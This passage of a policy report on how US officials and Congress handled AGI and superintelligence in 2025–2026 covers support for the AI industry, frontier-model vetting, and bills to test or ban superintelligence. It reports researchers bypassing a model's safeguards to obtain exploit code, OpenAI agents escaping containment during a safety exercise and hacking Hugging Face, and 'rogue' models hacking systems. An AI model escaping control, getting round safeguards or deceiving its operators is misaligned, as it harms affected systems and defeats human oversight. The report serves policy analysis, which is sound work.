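| Permits and land | Help for data centres of all sizes, mostly to run finished models | Priority for large training sites, with strict security | Helped large sites and component makers, whatever the AI was for |
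| Ohio power | Several sites, or a campus open to many customers | Power in return for progress on general ability, or for federal use of the computers | Power on a huge scale, with public terms about bills, jobs and clean-up |
| Tax | Extra help for firms that buy AI and retrain their staff | Credits that loss-making laboratories could turn into cash | Immediate deductions for equipment and research in every industry |
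| Loans and shares | Loans for firms adopting AI | Guarantees or shares for the leading laboratories | Backed power companies and chip makers, and ruled out a bailout |
| State laws | One set of rules for everyone who uses AI | Relief from rules on frontier developers | Challenged both kinds of law |

The tax deductions and the order against state laws do little to show whether officials are aiming at AGI or broad adoption, since they might have chosen similar measures for either. The refusal of a bailout is weaker evidence against an AGI strategy than it seems, because a government that wanted AGI could let OpenAI fail and rely on the other four companies. The refusal would be harder to explain if officials believed that a lead in AGI would be decisive.

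The Ohio campus fits an AGI aim best because of its size. A company can serve its customers from many sites around the country, but training a very large model is easier when the chips are close together. But the campus could also run finished models for millions of users, and the old enrichment site had other attractions, such as federal ownership and a community that needed jobs. The absence of any request for AGI in the published terms is harder to explain away, because setting those terms was the government's best chance to make one if it wanted AGI from the project.

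Federal support for private laboratories doesn't fit a strategy of broad adoption very well either. Nearly all of it goes to companies that build or supply data centres, and very little to the small manufacturers and hospitals that are supposed to adopt AI. If slow adoption is the main obstacle, as the Action Plan maintains, cheaper electricity for OpenAI addresses it only indirectly.

Federal support best fits a third aim, which is to get as much of the AI industry as possible to build in the United States. That would explain why the government counts megawatts, dollars and jobs, and why it helps turbine makers as readily as it helps laboratories. With this aim, officials can also keep helping companies pursue AGI without deciding whether they want those companies to succeed.

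OpenAI's lease covers all but about two of the Ohio campus's ten gigawatts. If the government still has a say over the remaining power, requiring the next tenant to serve small businesses would point towards adoption, while requiring it to train a model for the government would point towards AGI.

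## Does federal control over new frontier models show that AGI has become a state concern?

Until the middle of 2026, the federal government helped the frontier laboratories build and interfered little in what they released. Then, within a month, President Trump signed an order on vetting new models, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited the release of another at officials' request. The officials were mainly worried about hacking, and in April Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at it. A model that can break into banks and power grids is a problem for a government whether or not it is close to AGI.

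### What the June order does

Trump had planned to sign an order in May in front of technology executives. According to Lawfare, the White House cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from former AI czar David Sacks and others in the industry. The loudest objection was that the order would slow American developers in the race with China. Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed a version that cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30.

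The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Homeland Security agency for cyber defence 60 days to set up a system that works like this:

1. The NSA director decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability and consulting other officials, including the president's science adviser.
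2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered.
3. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose which partners get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, though many summaries say they come before the public release. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the public may therefore wait longer than a month.

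The June order's threshold measures only hacking ability. A model could outperform every human scientist and still fall below it if it was mediocre at breaking into computers, while a narrow tool that only finds software flaws might be covered. The order omits the other abilities listed for testing in Biden's memorandum, such as automating AI development, and does not mention AGI.

Part of the order is about adoption. It required officials to help agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate, and it names rural hospitals and community banks as examples. It also set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of patches.

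Section 3(c) says that the section does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without a statute, and that the courts would quickly stop any attempt. Ten days later, his administration turned to a different law.

### Two models withdrawn and one held back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos has fewer and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both. Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no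 quick way to check nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the danger. The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that eight other models could produce the same demonstration. One was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, so if Anthropic is right, the government was keeping from foreigners a capability that a Chinese company already offered them.

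Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, and the government's worry was understandable. Only the safeguards kept Fable's users from the abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic describes as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. The company also concedes that no safeguards are likely to be perfect. An official who learned that someone had got through them might well want to stop access before studying the details.

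Commerce restored some American organisations' access to Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day, after nearly three weeks offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised designated agencies early access to important new models and their safeguards, rapid warnings about ways to bypass those safeguards, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.

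In that last promise, Anthropic offered a share of its compute for testing and security research, not for training a federal model. The promise is relevant because a government pursuing AGI might also demand a share of a laboratory's compute. None of the published commitments requires Anthropic to make its models more capable.

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners. It said the government had requested this and knew who the partners were. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, describes the partners as vetted by the federal government, and quotes OpenAI's view that such a process should not become "the long-term default". *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes the change more bluntly. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

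### Is this licensing?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the most detailed argument that AGI has become a state concern. He argues that no single step creates a licensing regime, but that officials now set the standard a model must meet, help decide who gets early access and determine when the public can have it. OpenAI agreed to the officials' request two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Conner sees the export controls as an implicit threat to every later developer.

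Some people well to Conner's right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the programme a de facto involuntary preapproval regime. The same think tank asked in 2025 for real-time federal monitoring of frontier development, so it would be inconsistent for it to object to government interest in itself.

The White House has denied that it oversees AI models. In a social media post quoted by King & Spalding, it said "that level of government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that in September Vice President Vance still preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

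Conner's argument fits June and July better. The export controls did require a licence for foreign access, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped the requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Just Security was probably right that courts would reject a permit system with no law behind it. But Commerce has broad powers over exports, and a company losing customers every day has a strong reason to negotiate instead of suing.

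It is harder to say whether a standing system exists, because the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the advocacy group Protect Democracy to get information about the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article for Lawfare, also calls the arrangement de facto licensing and lists what remained unclear: which models it covers, who may see the framework, and whether developers can still share models with foreign governments.

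Secrecy makes abuse easier. Conner imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. Hostility toward Anthropic may also explain the June order to the company, which was already fighting the Pentagon over military use of its models. Adam Thierer, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), thought the administration's first priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic".

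Concern about hacking explains the controls on both Anthropic and GPT-5.6. Hostility may explain why officials treated Anthropic so roughly, but it doesn't explain the limits on GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the government and had just won classified work from the Pentagon. The controls looked improvised in both cases. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

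### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, the day he renamed AI, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord is voluntary, and *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports it as "morally binding." Its four layers are safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by the company's board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

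The companies had no deadlines until 3 December, when they met the administration's Super Intelligence Force. By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every December deadline by hiring people and publishing a plan, without a completed audit.

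Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. Its vice chairs include Emil Michael, who joined the administration as the Pentagon's research chief, Scott Kupor, who joined it to run the federal personnel office, and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chair of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025. The Force adopted its charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Its visible work so far has been to agree on dates with companies that volunteered, so any power it has to compel companies probably comes from its members' own agencies. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it might have a case against a company that announced an audit and never held one.

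One part of the accord goes further than anything in the June order. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a White House statement that commits the companies to controls that "monitor the alignment of models" in critical areas, so that models do not get into computer systems "in unexpected ways". These controls address what a model might do by itself, which the 2025 Action Plan never discussed. Officials did not need a theory of AGI to worry about this, since by August Conner was already citing numerous disclosed incidents of "rogue" models hacking. But people who fear losing control of AGI have described the same problem for years, and the administration has now at least asked companies to watch for it.

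### Where CAISI fits in

Before June, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had done most of the government's evaluation of frontier models. The order does not name CAISI. It gives the NSA the power to decide which models are covered, and provides for consultation with the Commerce Department through the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency. Lawfare stresses this move from a civilian standards office to the security establishment.

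CAISI still does some of the testing. It examined Fable's safeguards before and after the June changes and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own specialists rated highly the same safeguards that had just led another part of the government to take the model away. They may have reached that view only after 12 June, and strong safeguards can still have a flaw. But the episode suggests that other parts of the government make the decisions, with CAISI as an adviser.

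Anthropic describes nearly two years of work with the government on pre-release tests of frontier models before the order, and officials had helped probe Fable's defences in the weeks before its launch. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) therefore seems to overstate the change when it calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating such models before release. The order did change the effect of a test result, which can now put a model in an official category.

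The NSA is a sensible choice for judging hacking ability because it has experts and can keep the tests secret, whereas publishing them would help attackers. It has less reason to look for other signs that AI is becoming general, such as the ability to run a research project or learn a new job. CAISI has planned some work of that kind, but its budget is small.

### Preparing for AGI under another name?

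These measures do not meet the tests for pursuing AGI. They set no target for general ability, and a more capable model gets more scrutiny, at least if it is also better at hacking. They come closer to meeting the test for preparing for AGI, because officials are examining frontier models before release and have shown that they will stop one, which goes beyond Biden's memorandum.

The United States has treated software as a security matter before. Until the 1990s it restricted exports of strong encryption as though it were a weapon, and nobody took this as a sign that the government expected AGI. In 2026, however, officials withdrew a general-purpose commercial product because of one of the many things it could do. Anthropic says it had deployed the product to hundreds of millions of people. The withdrawal is the clearest sign so far that the government does not regard frontier models as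 ordinary software. Whether the government is also preparing for AGI depends on what else it has in place.

| What a plan for AGI would need | What was publicly in place by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A way to notice AGI approaching | Classified hacking tests, and some work at CAISI on AI progress |
| Tests of whether a model can automate AI research | No such test in the June order |
| A way to catch models acting against their operators' wishes | Monitoring by the companies themselves, due to start under the accord |
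| Power to stop a dangerous model | Export controls, which officials used to cut off foreign users |
| Oversight of models that companies use but do not release | Voluntary requests about models under development, and perhaps the accord's audits |

The last row is the most serious gap. The first stage of the decisive-lead argument, in which AI takes over most AI research, would happen inside a laboratory, and a company could reach it without offering the model to any customers. The June order's 30-day period ends when a developer shares a model with partners, so it would not apply to a model that the developer kept to itself.

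The government has built a way to respond to models that are very good at hacking, which only partly prepares it for AGI. An official who needed to stop a far more capable system would at least know whom to call at each company and which law to try first. But someone planning for AGI would probably not have made hacking the only ability that triggers a review.

### Does control slow the laboratories or protect them?

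RANE argues that the controls threaten to slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory, both in developing models and in selling them abroad. The controls affect development and sales differently, because the review delays a model's release rather than research. While officials test a finished model, its developer can go on training the next one and use the finished model to help. The company loses revenue and customer feedback, which matters, but much less than losing a month of research would. Sacks had put the American lead over China at six to nine months, so a one-month delay in research would use up between a ninth and a sixth of it.

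A government racing to AGI would lose fairly little by controlling new frontier models as a precaution, and it might even want to go further and keep the best ones in the US. The controls do more harm if the government mainly wants the world to run on American AI, because they make its customers wait.

The laboratories also benefit from the arrangement. The clearinghouse may help them deal with the flaws their models find before criminals exploit those flaws, and a company that has been through federal testing can tell nervous customers so. The accord also lets the signatories write most of their own rules when they might otherwise face stricter ones. Anthropic has nonetheless asked for a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts. Such a law would restrict the company more often but more predictably.

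Federal control over frontier models conflicts most sharply with the full-stack export programme. On a Friday evening in June, the administration cut off all foreigners' access to the best model without notice or public explanation. Access returned in under three weeks, but a health minister choosing between American and Chinese suppliers would still have good reason to take the shutdown into account.

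## How has Congress dealt with AGI and superintelligence?

Members of Congress have been hearing about AGI since at least May 2023, when Sam Altman first testified to them. They have since questioned the heads of AI labs in public and in private, and have introduced bills to test, license or ban the most advanced AI. Only one provision that deals with AGI by name seems to have become law, and it orders the Pentagon to set up a committee. The U.S.-China Commission proposed in 2024 that the government build AGI, but no major bill would have it do so.

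### The first hearings

Altman testified on 16 May 2023 before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, with Josh Hawley as its senior Republican. Blumenthal quoted an earlier warning from Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Gary Marcus, who was also testifying, pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. Altman replied in general terms that it was the industry doing significant harm to the world.

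Only Marcus talked about AGI by name. He thought it would eventually replace a large share of human jobs but guessed that it might be 50 years away.

Altman's main request was for a new agency that would license any model above a certain level of ability and revoke the licences of developers who broke safety rules. The rules would include tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Such an agency would have been a fairly serious way to prepare for AGI, though Altman presented it as a response to powerful models in general.

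The subcommittee returned to the subject on 25 July, when it heard from Dario Amodei and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Bengio said researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, but he now thought it might take only a few years or decades. Russell wanted developers to build in an off switch for any system that copied itself or broke into other computers. Amodei focused on a nearer danger, that models might help people make biological weapons within two or three years.

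In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for legislation, never enacted, that kept the licensing idea. It called for an independent body to license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, and gave GPT-4 as an example. GPT-4 was already on sale, so the framework did not depend on a forecast of AGI.

### Private forums and a public roadmap

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary hearings were too slow for AI. He and three other senators, fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, held nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. Musk, Zuckerberg and Altman attended the first. The sessions were closed to the press, but many participants published written statements.

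The eighth forum, on 6 December, was about risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios". Its guests disagreed about whether these scenarios deserved the senators' time. Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects smarter-than-human AI built with current methods to be catastrophic. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, thought fears of extinction were overblown and would lead to bad regulation.

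The four senators published their conclusions in May 2024 as a roadmap for the Senate's committees. They noted that people disagreed about what AGI was and how to tell when it had arrived. They asked the committees to define it better with the help of experts, estimate how likely it was and how dangerous it would be, and then develop a policy. The roadmap set no deadline, and no committee seems to have produced an agreed definition since.

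The roadmap's best-known number was a target of at least $32 billion a year for civilian AI as soon as possible. The senators took this figure from the congressional commission on AI that Eric Schmidt had chaired. Agencies later estimated that they had about a tenth as much for civilian AI research in fiscal 2025. The senators wanted the money to pay for AI research and its uses across the government, so even the full $32 billion would not have been an AGI programme.

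### Insiders, and a bill two weeks before the deadline

Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee heard from former AI laboratory staff on 17 September 2024. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said the beliefs of insiders and the public differed most on AGI. She said many people outside the industry took it for science fiction or a marketing term, while the leading companies were seriously trying to build it. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, thought AGI could plausibly arrive in as little as three years.

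Both witnesses, Toner and Saunders, wanted the government to learn more about what the laboratories were doing, partly by protecting employees who reported dangers. In May 2025 Charles Grassley, a Republican, introduced a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. The witnesses had cited AGI as a reason for such protection, but an employee reporting a badly secured chatbot would need it too.

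A separate group of senators, led by the Republican Mitt Romney, had been working on catastrophic risks since the spring. Their Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, introduced in December 2024, would mostly have set up a safety regulator, though its title suggests a bill for an AI race. A new Commerce Department office would have reviewed frontier models before release for their potential to help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. Large data centres and sellers of advanced chips would have had to file reports and check who their customers were.

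The bill set its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ training operations, the same as the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order. It focused on what people might do with a model, so a system that counted as AGI could have passed the review if it did not make such attacks easier. The bill expired when that Congress ended, two weeks after Romney introduced it. Romney retired from the Senate the same day.

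### Two hearings about China

The mood had changed by May 2025, when Ted Cruz titled a Senate Commerce Committee hearing "Winning the AI Race" and senators mostly asked Altman and three other executives about chips, power and exports. Altman, who had proposed a licensing agency two years earlier, told them that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. Chinese models had become much better over those two years, which gave him some reason to change his mind, but OpenAI had also become one of the most valuable companies in the world and had more to lose from a regulator.

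AGI received more attention on 25 June, when the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI had to lead. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he expected truly transformative AI by the end of 2026. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, distinguished ordinary commercial and military competition from a race to superintelligence, and said that race endangered both the United States and China.

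Members raised the subject themselves this time. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, asked whether any country, including the United States, could lose control of an AGI or superintelligence that the world would then have to deal with. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people knew it was safe, and that he was drafting an "AGI Safety Act". The bill, which would require AGI to comply with human laws and values, has not become law.

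A hearing on beating China led at least one member of Congress to propose limits on AGI, roughly the opposite of what the U.S.-China Commission had hoped for when it cited the same competition.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the most detailed plan for dealing with superintelligence in September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) opens by describing AI as advancing "toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains". Its system of testing would work like this:

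1. The Energy Department has 90 days to set up a programme for testing any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The department can propose a different definition, but Congress has to approve it.
2. Developers must take part and, if asked, hand over a model's code, training data and weights.
3. The programme runs classified tests for dangers such as loss of control, deception of the developers and use as a weapon by foreign adversaries. It then gives the developer a report.
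4. A developer that does not cooperate may not release the model, and faces a fine of at least $1 million a day.
5. Within 360 days the energy secretary recommends a permanent system of oversight to Congress. The programme itself ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

The bill does not require a model to pass any test before release. A developer may release its model once it has joined the programme and supplied what the department asked for. If tests showed that a model would probably deceive its operators, the department could report this and recommend new rules, but the bill gives it no power to stop the release. The ban on release also covers only access by people outside the company.

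However, the duty to take part starts earlier, once a company has taken steps to begin a training run. Officials could therefore examine a model that its developer did not plan to release. The June 2026 executive order on frontier models has no comparable requirement.

The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" as a system that meets three conditions or could easily be modified to meet them. The system must be able to work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks, and potentially be able to change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. The second condition alone is close to many definitions of AGI, and the third adds the danger that worries the sponsors.

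The bill would require officials to propose ways of "preventing or managing" superintelligence, including "potential nationalization", if they thought it was likely. Aschenbrenner also expected the government to take over the development of superintelligence, but he wanted it to win a race. In the bill, nationalisation is one of several options that Congress might want for controlling or preventing superintelligence.

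Some of the bill's definitions are very loose. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that wrote 600 words when asked for 500 would qualify. The looseness does little harm in this bill, because the only consequence of such an incident is more data for the programme.

Legisletter's *S. 2938* shows no action on the bill since Hawley introduced it and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee on the same day. Cruz, the committee's chair, has generally favoured lighter regulation.

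### What Congress ordered the Pentagon to do

The provision that did become law began as a bill by Rounds, who co-wrote the 2024 roadmap. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), introduced on 31 July 2025, would have required the defence secretary to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" by 1 April 2026. In the annual defence authorisation act that the House and Senate agreed on in December, it was called the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee", but DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) shows that its duties still included AGI.

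The provision is section 1535 of the act for fiscal 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* gives its basic terms. The committee reports to the defence secretary and meets every quarter, and it kept the April deadline from Rounds's bill. Senior defence officials sit on it, and they have four main jobs:

- **Forecasting.** They analyse how advanced AI is likely to develop, including the paths by which AGI might arrive and how soon, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*.
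- **Watching rivals.** They assess how much progress adversaries and competitors have made towards AGI.
- **Risk.** They study the threats and write policies to reduce them.
- **Adoption.** They develop policies for how the department should take up advanced AI.

Lawfare describes the overall purpose as planning for advanced systems such as AGI. The roadmap had called for Senate committees to do roughly the same, but the work now belongs to one department, whose officials will naturally think first about war. Because of its adoption duty, the committee could also conclude that the Pentagon should be ready to use AGI as soon as somebody builds it. That would still be preparation, because section 1535 does not direct the department to build AGI itself.

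The same act contains several more practical measures. One orders a team to set standards for testing the AI models the Pentagon buys, and another creates a task force for "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where staff can experiment with AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes both. The National Security Agency must also write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states. This would help a laboratory close to AGI as well as one selling office software. The Institute for Law & AI counts the steering committee among the act's most important provisions for government oversight of AI.

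It is unclear whether the committee met its April deadline, because its officials could have started work without announcing it. Its report to Congress is not due until 31 January 2027 and does not seem to be public yet. The Pentagon has shown little enthusiasm for the subject elsewhere. Three weeks after the act became law, Hegseth signed an AI strategy that did not mention AGI.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

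On 3 September 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced that they would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* presented the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that people can't control. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders also cited a recent incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

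In March of that year he had introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. In June he proposed a sovereign wealth fund, funded by a one-time tax on the shares of the largest AI companies.

The sponsors introduced the full Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Trump had told the UN General Assembly a day earlier that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Sanders wanted prison sentences for people who build superintelligence, but Trump was proposing the word as a new name for all AI.

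The bill has both a permanent ban and a temporary pause. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would cover work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, companies building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. They would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

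| | Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Sanders-Casar bill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training threshold for advanced AI | More than 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations or more |
| Definition of superintelligence | Long autonomous work, human-level performance at most tasks and a potential to escape control, all together | Better than people at most tasks, or able to destroy or disempower humanity |
| What happens to a system that qualifies | Officials propose options to Congress | Nobody may build or deploy it |
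| Main penalty | A fine of at least $1 million a day for refusing to cooperate | Up to 20 years in prison |
| Responsible body | Energy Department | New Department of Artificial Intelligence |

Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the lower threshold would extend the pause to work on models at a level companies reached more than three years ago.

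In their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compared the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also proposed a "corporate death penalty". The new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and the destruction of any superintelligence already built.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The report described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

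### Would it ban the AI people already use?

The bill would also ban any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six it lists include the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to get around restrictions and hack into computers, to deceive people, and to modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company.

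*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that current models already have some of these traits. It cites the sponsors' press release, which says that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The article also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. An executive who didn't intend to build anything illegal might therefore face prison for ignoring an obvious risk that a model had one of the traits.

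Reason is right about the drafting. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and hoped the technology would lead to medical breakthroughs. He is right that the bill would not pause smaller systems, but a frontier model that could write good software would probably also speed up AI research. The ban on precursors would keep such a model illegal even after the new department had written its rules and ended the pause. The department could perhaps order developers to remove the dangerous abilities, as the sponsors envisage in their summary, but it would be hard to remove a model's ability to help with AI research without also making it much worse at programming.

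The sponsors have a good reason to ban some kind of precursor, though. If the law applied only to superintelligence itself, officials could not enforce it until somebody had built a system that might be too powerful to stop. Covering systems that a company uses only internally makes sense for the same reason. Officials have to act on earlier signs, but it is hard to choose signs that current products don't already show.

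A different problem is that the main definition covers systems well below superintelligence in its usual sense. Under the sponsors' summary of 3 September, the bill would have banned systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, which is AGI under most definitions. The bill introduced three weeks later sets a higher bar, covering systems that beat people at most tasks. Anyone who agreed with Huang and Brockman that AGI had arrived that month might think that OpenAI's newest model would be illegal under the bill, or nearly so. A judge would also have to decide which people to compare a system with, and on which tasks.

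Some people in the technology industry also object on strategic grounds to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would have the new department work with the State Department on such an agreement, and Sanders urged Trump to discuss a ban with Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week. But the pause would start immediately, whatever China did. The Alliance for Secure AI, which had called for a deal between Trump and Xi, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

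On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced a more measured one, the Stop Rogue AI Act. Common Dreams reports that it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. Such guidelines might well prevent accidents with existing agents, but a company determined to build superintelligence could ignore them.

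### Self-improvement becomes the target

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, took a narrower approach. In late September he described a planned Human Control Over AI Act that would ban models that recursively improve themselves or change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. Stan (2026) gives the details in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*.

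The agency would license both the training and the release of frontier models, and independent auditors inside each laboratory would report directly to it. Employees who disabled a kill switch would face criminal penalties. Khanna based the plan on talks with AI safety non-profits, including Bourgon's institute, which had been trying to persuade senators to take such dangers seriously since at least the 2023 forums.

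The Democrats' victory in the November midterms gave these ideas a better chance of reaching a vote. Within days, *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* (Wilkins, 2026) described incoming Democrats as preparing many new rules for the technology industry. One congresswoman called for a superintelligence ban and a pause on advanced AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.

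By then Casar was concentrating on self-improvement. The evaluation group METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI use in research and development. The next day Casar posted "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement. He later told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" on this should be a priority for the new Congress and might even win Republican votes.

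The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a short bill that uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it, as Reason points out. At one extreme, engineers at an AI company who use a chatbot to find errors in their code are already using AI to build better AI. At the other, a system might design, train and test its successor with nobody checking its work. Most laboratories are somewhere in between, and a law would have to say where in that range recursive self-improvement begins.

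One option is to ban systems that start training runs or change their own safeguards without human approval. Inspectors could check a company's records for this, although the company might comply by having an employee approve a stream of requests with little review. Another option is to limit how much AI speeds up AI research, which is closer to the danger but much harder to measure. Khanna's wording is closer to the first option because it focuses on what models do on their own.

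The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues that automated AI research is dangerous and urgent enough for Congress to set up a special committee drawn from both chambers before it tries to settle these issues. Such a committee could consider the whole problem, whereas AI bills currently go to whichever committee has authority over commerce, energy or the armed forces, and each sees only part of it. The 2023 forums were also supposed to speed up Congress's work on AI, but they led mainly to a roadmap.

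### Why so little became law

| Measure | Approach to AGI or superintelligence | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| U.S.-China Commission's proposal, November 2024 | Pursue | A recommendation that Congress has not acted on |
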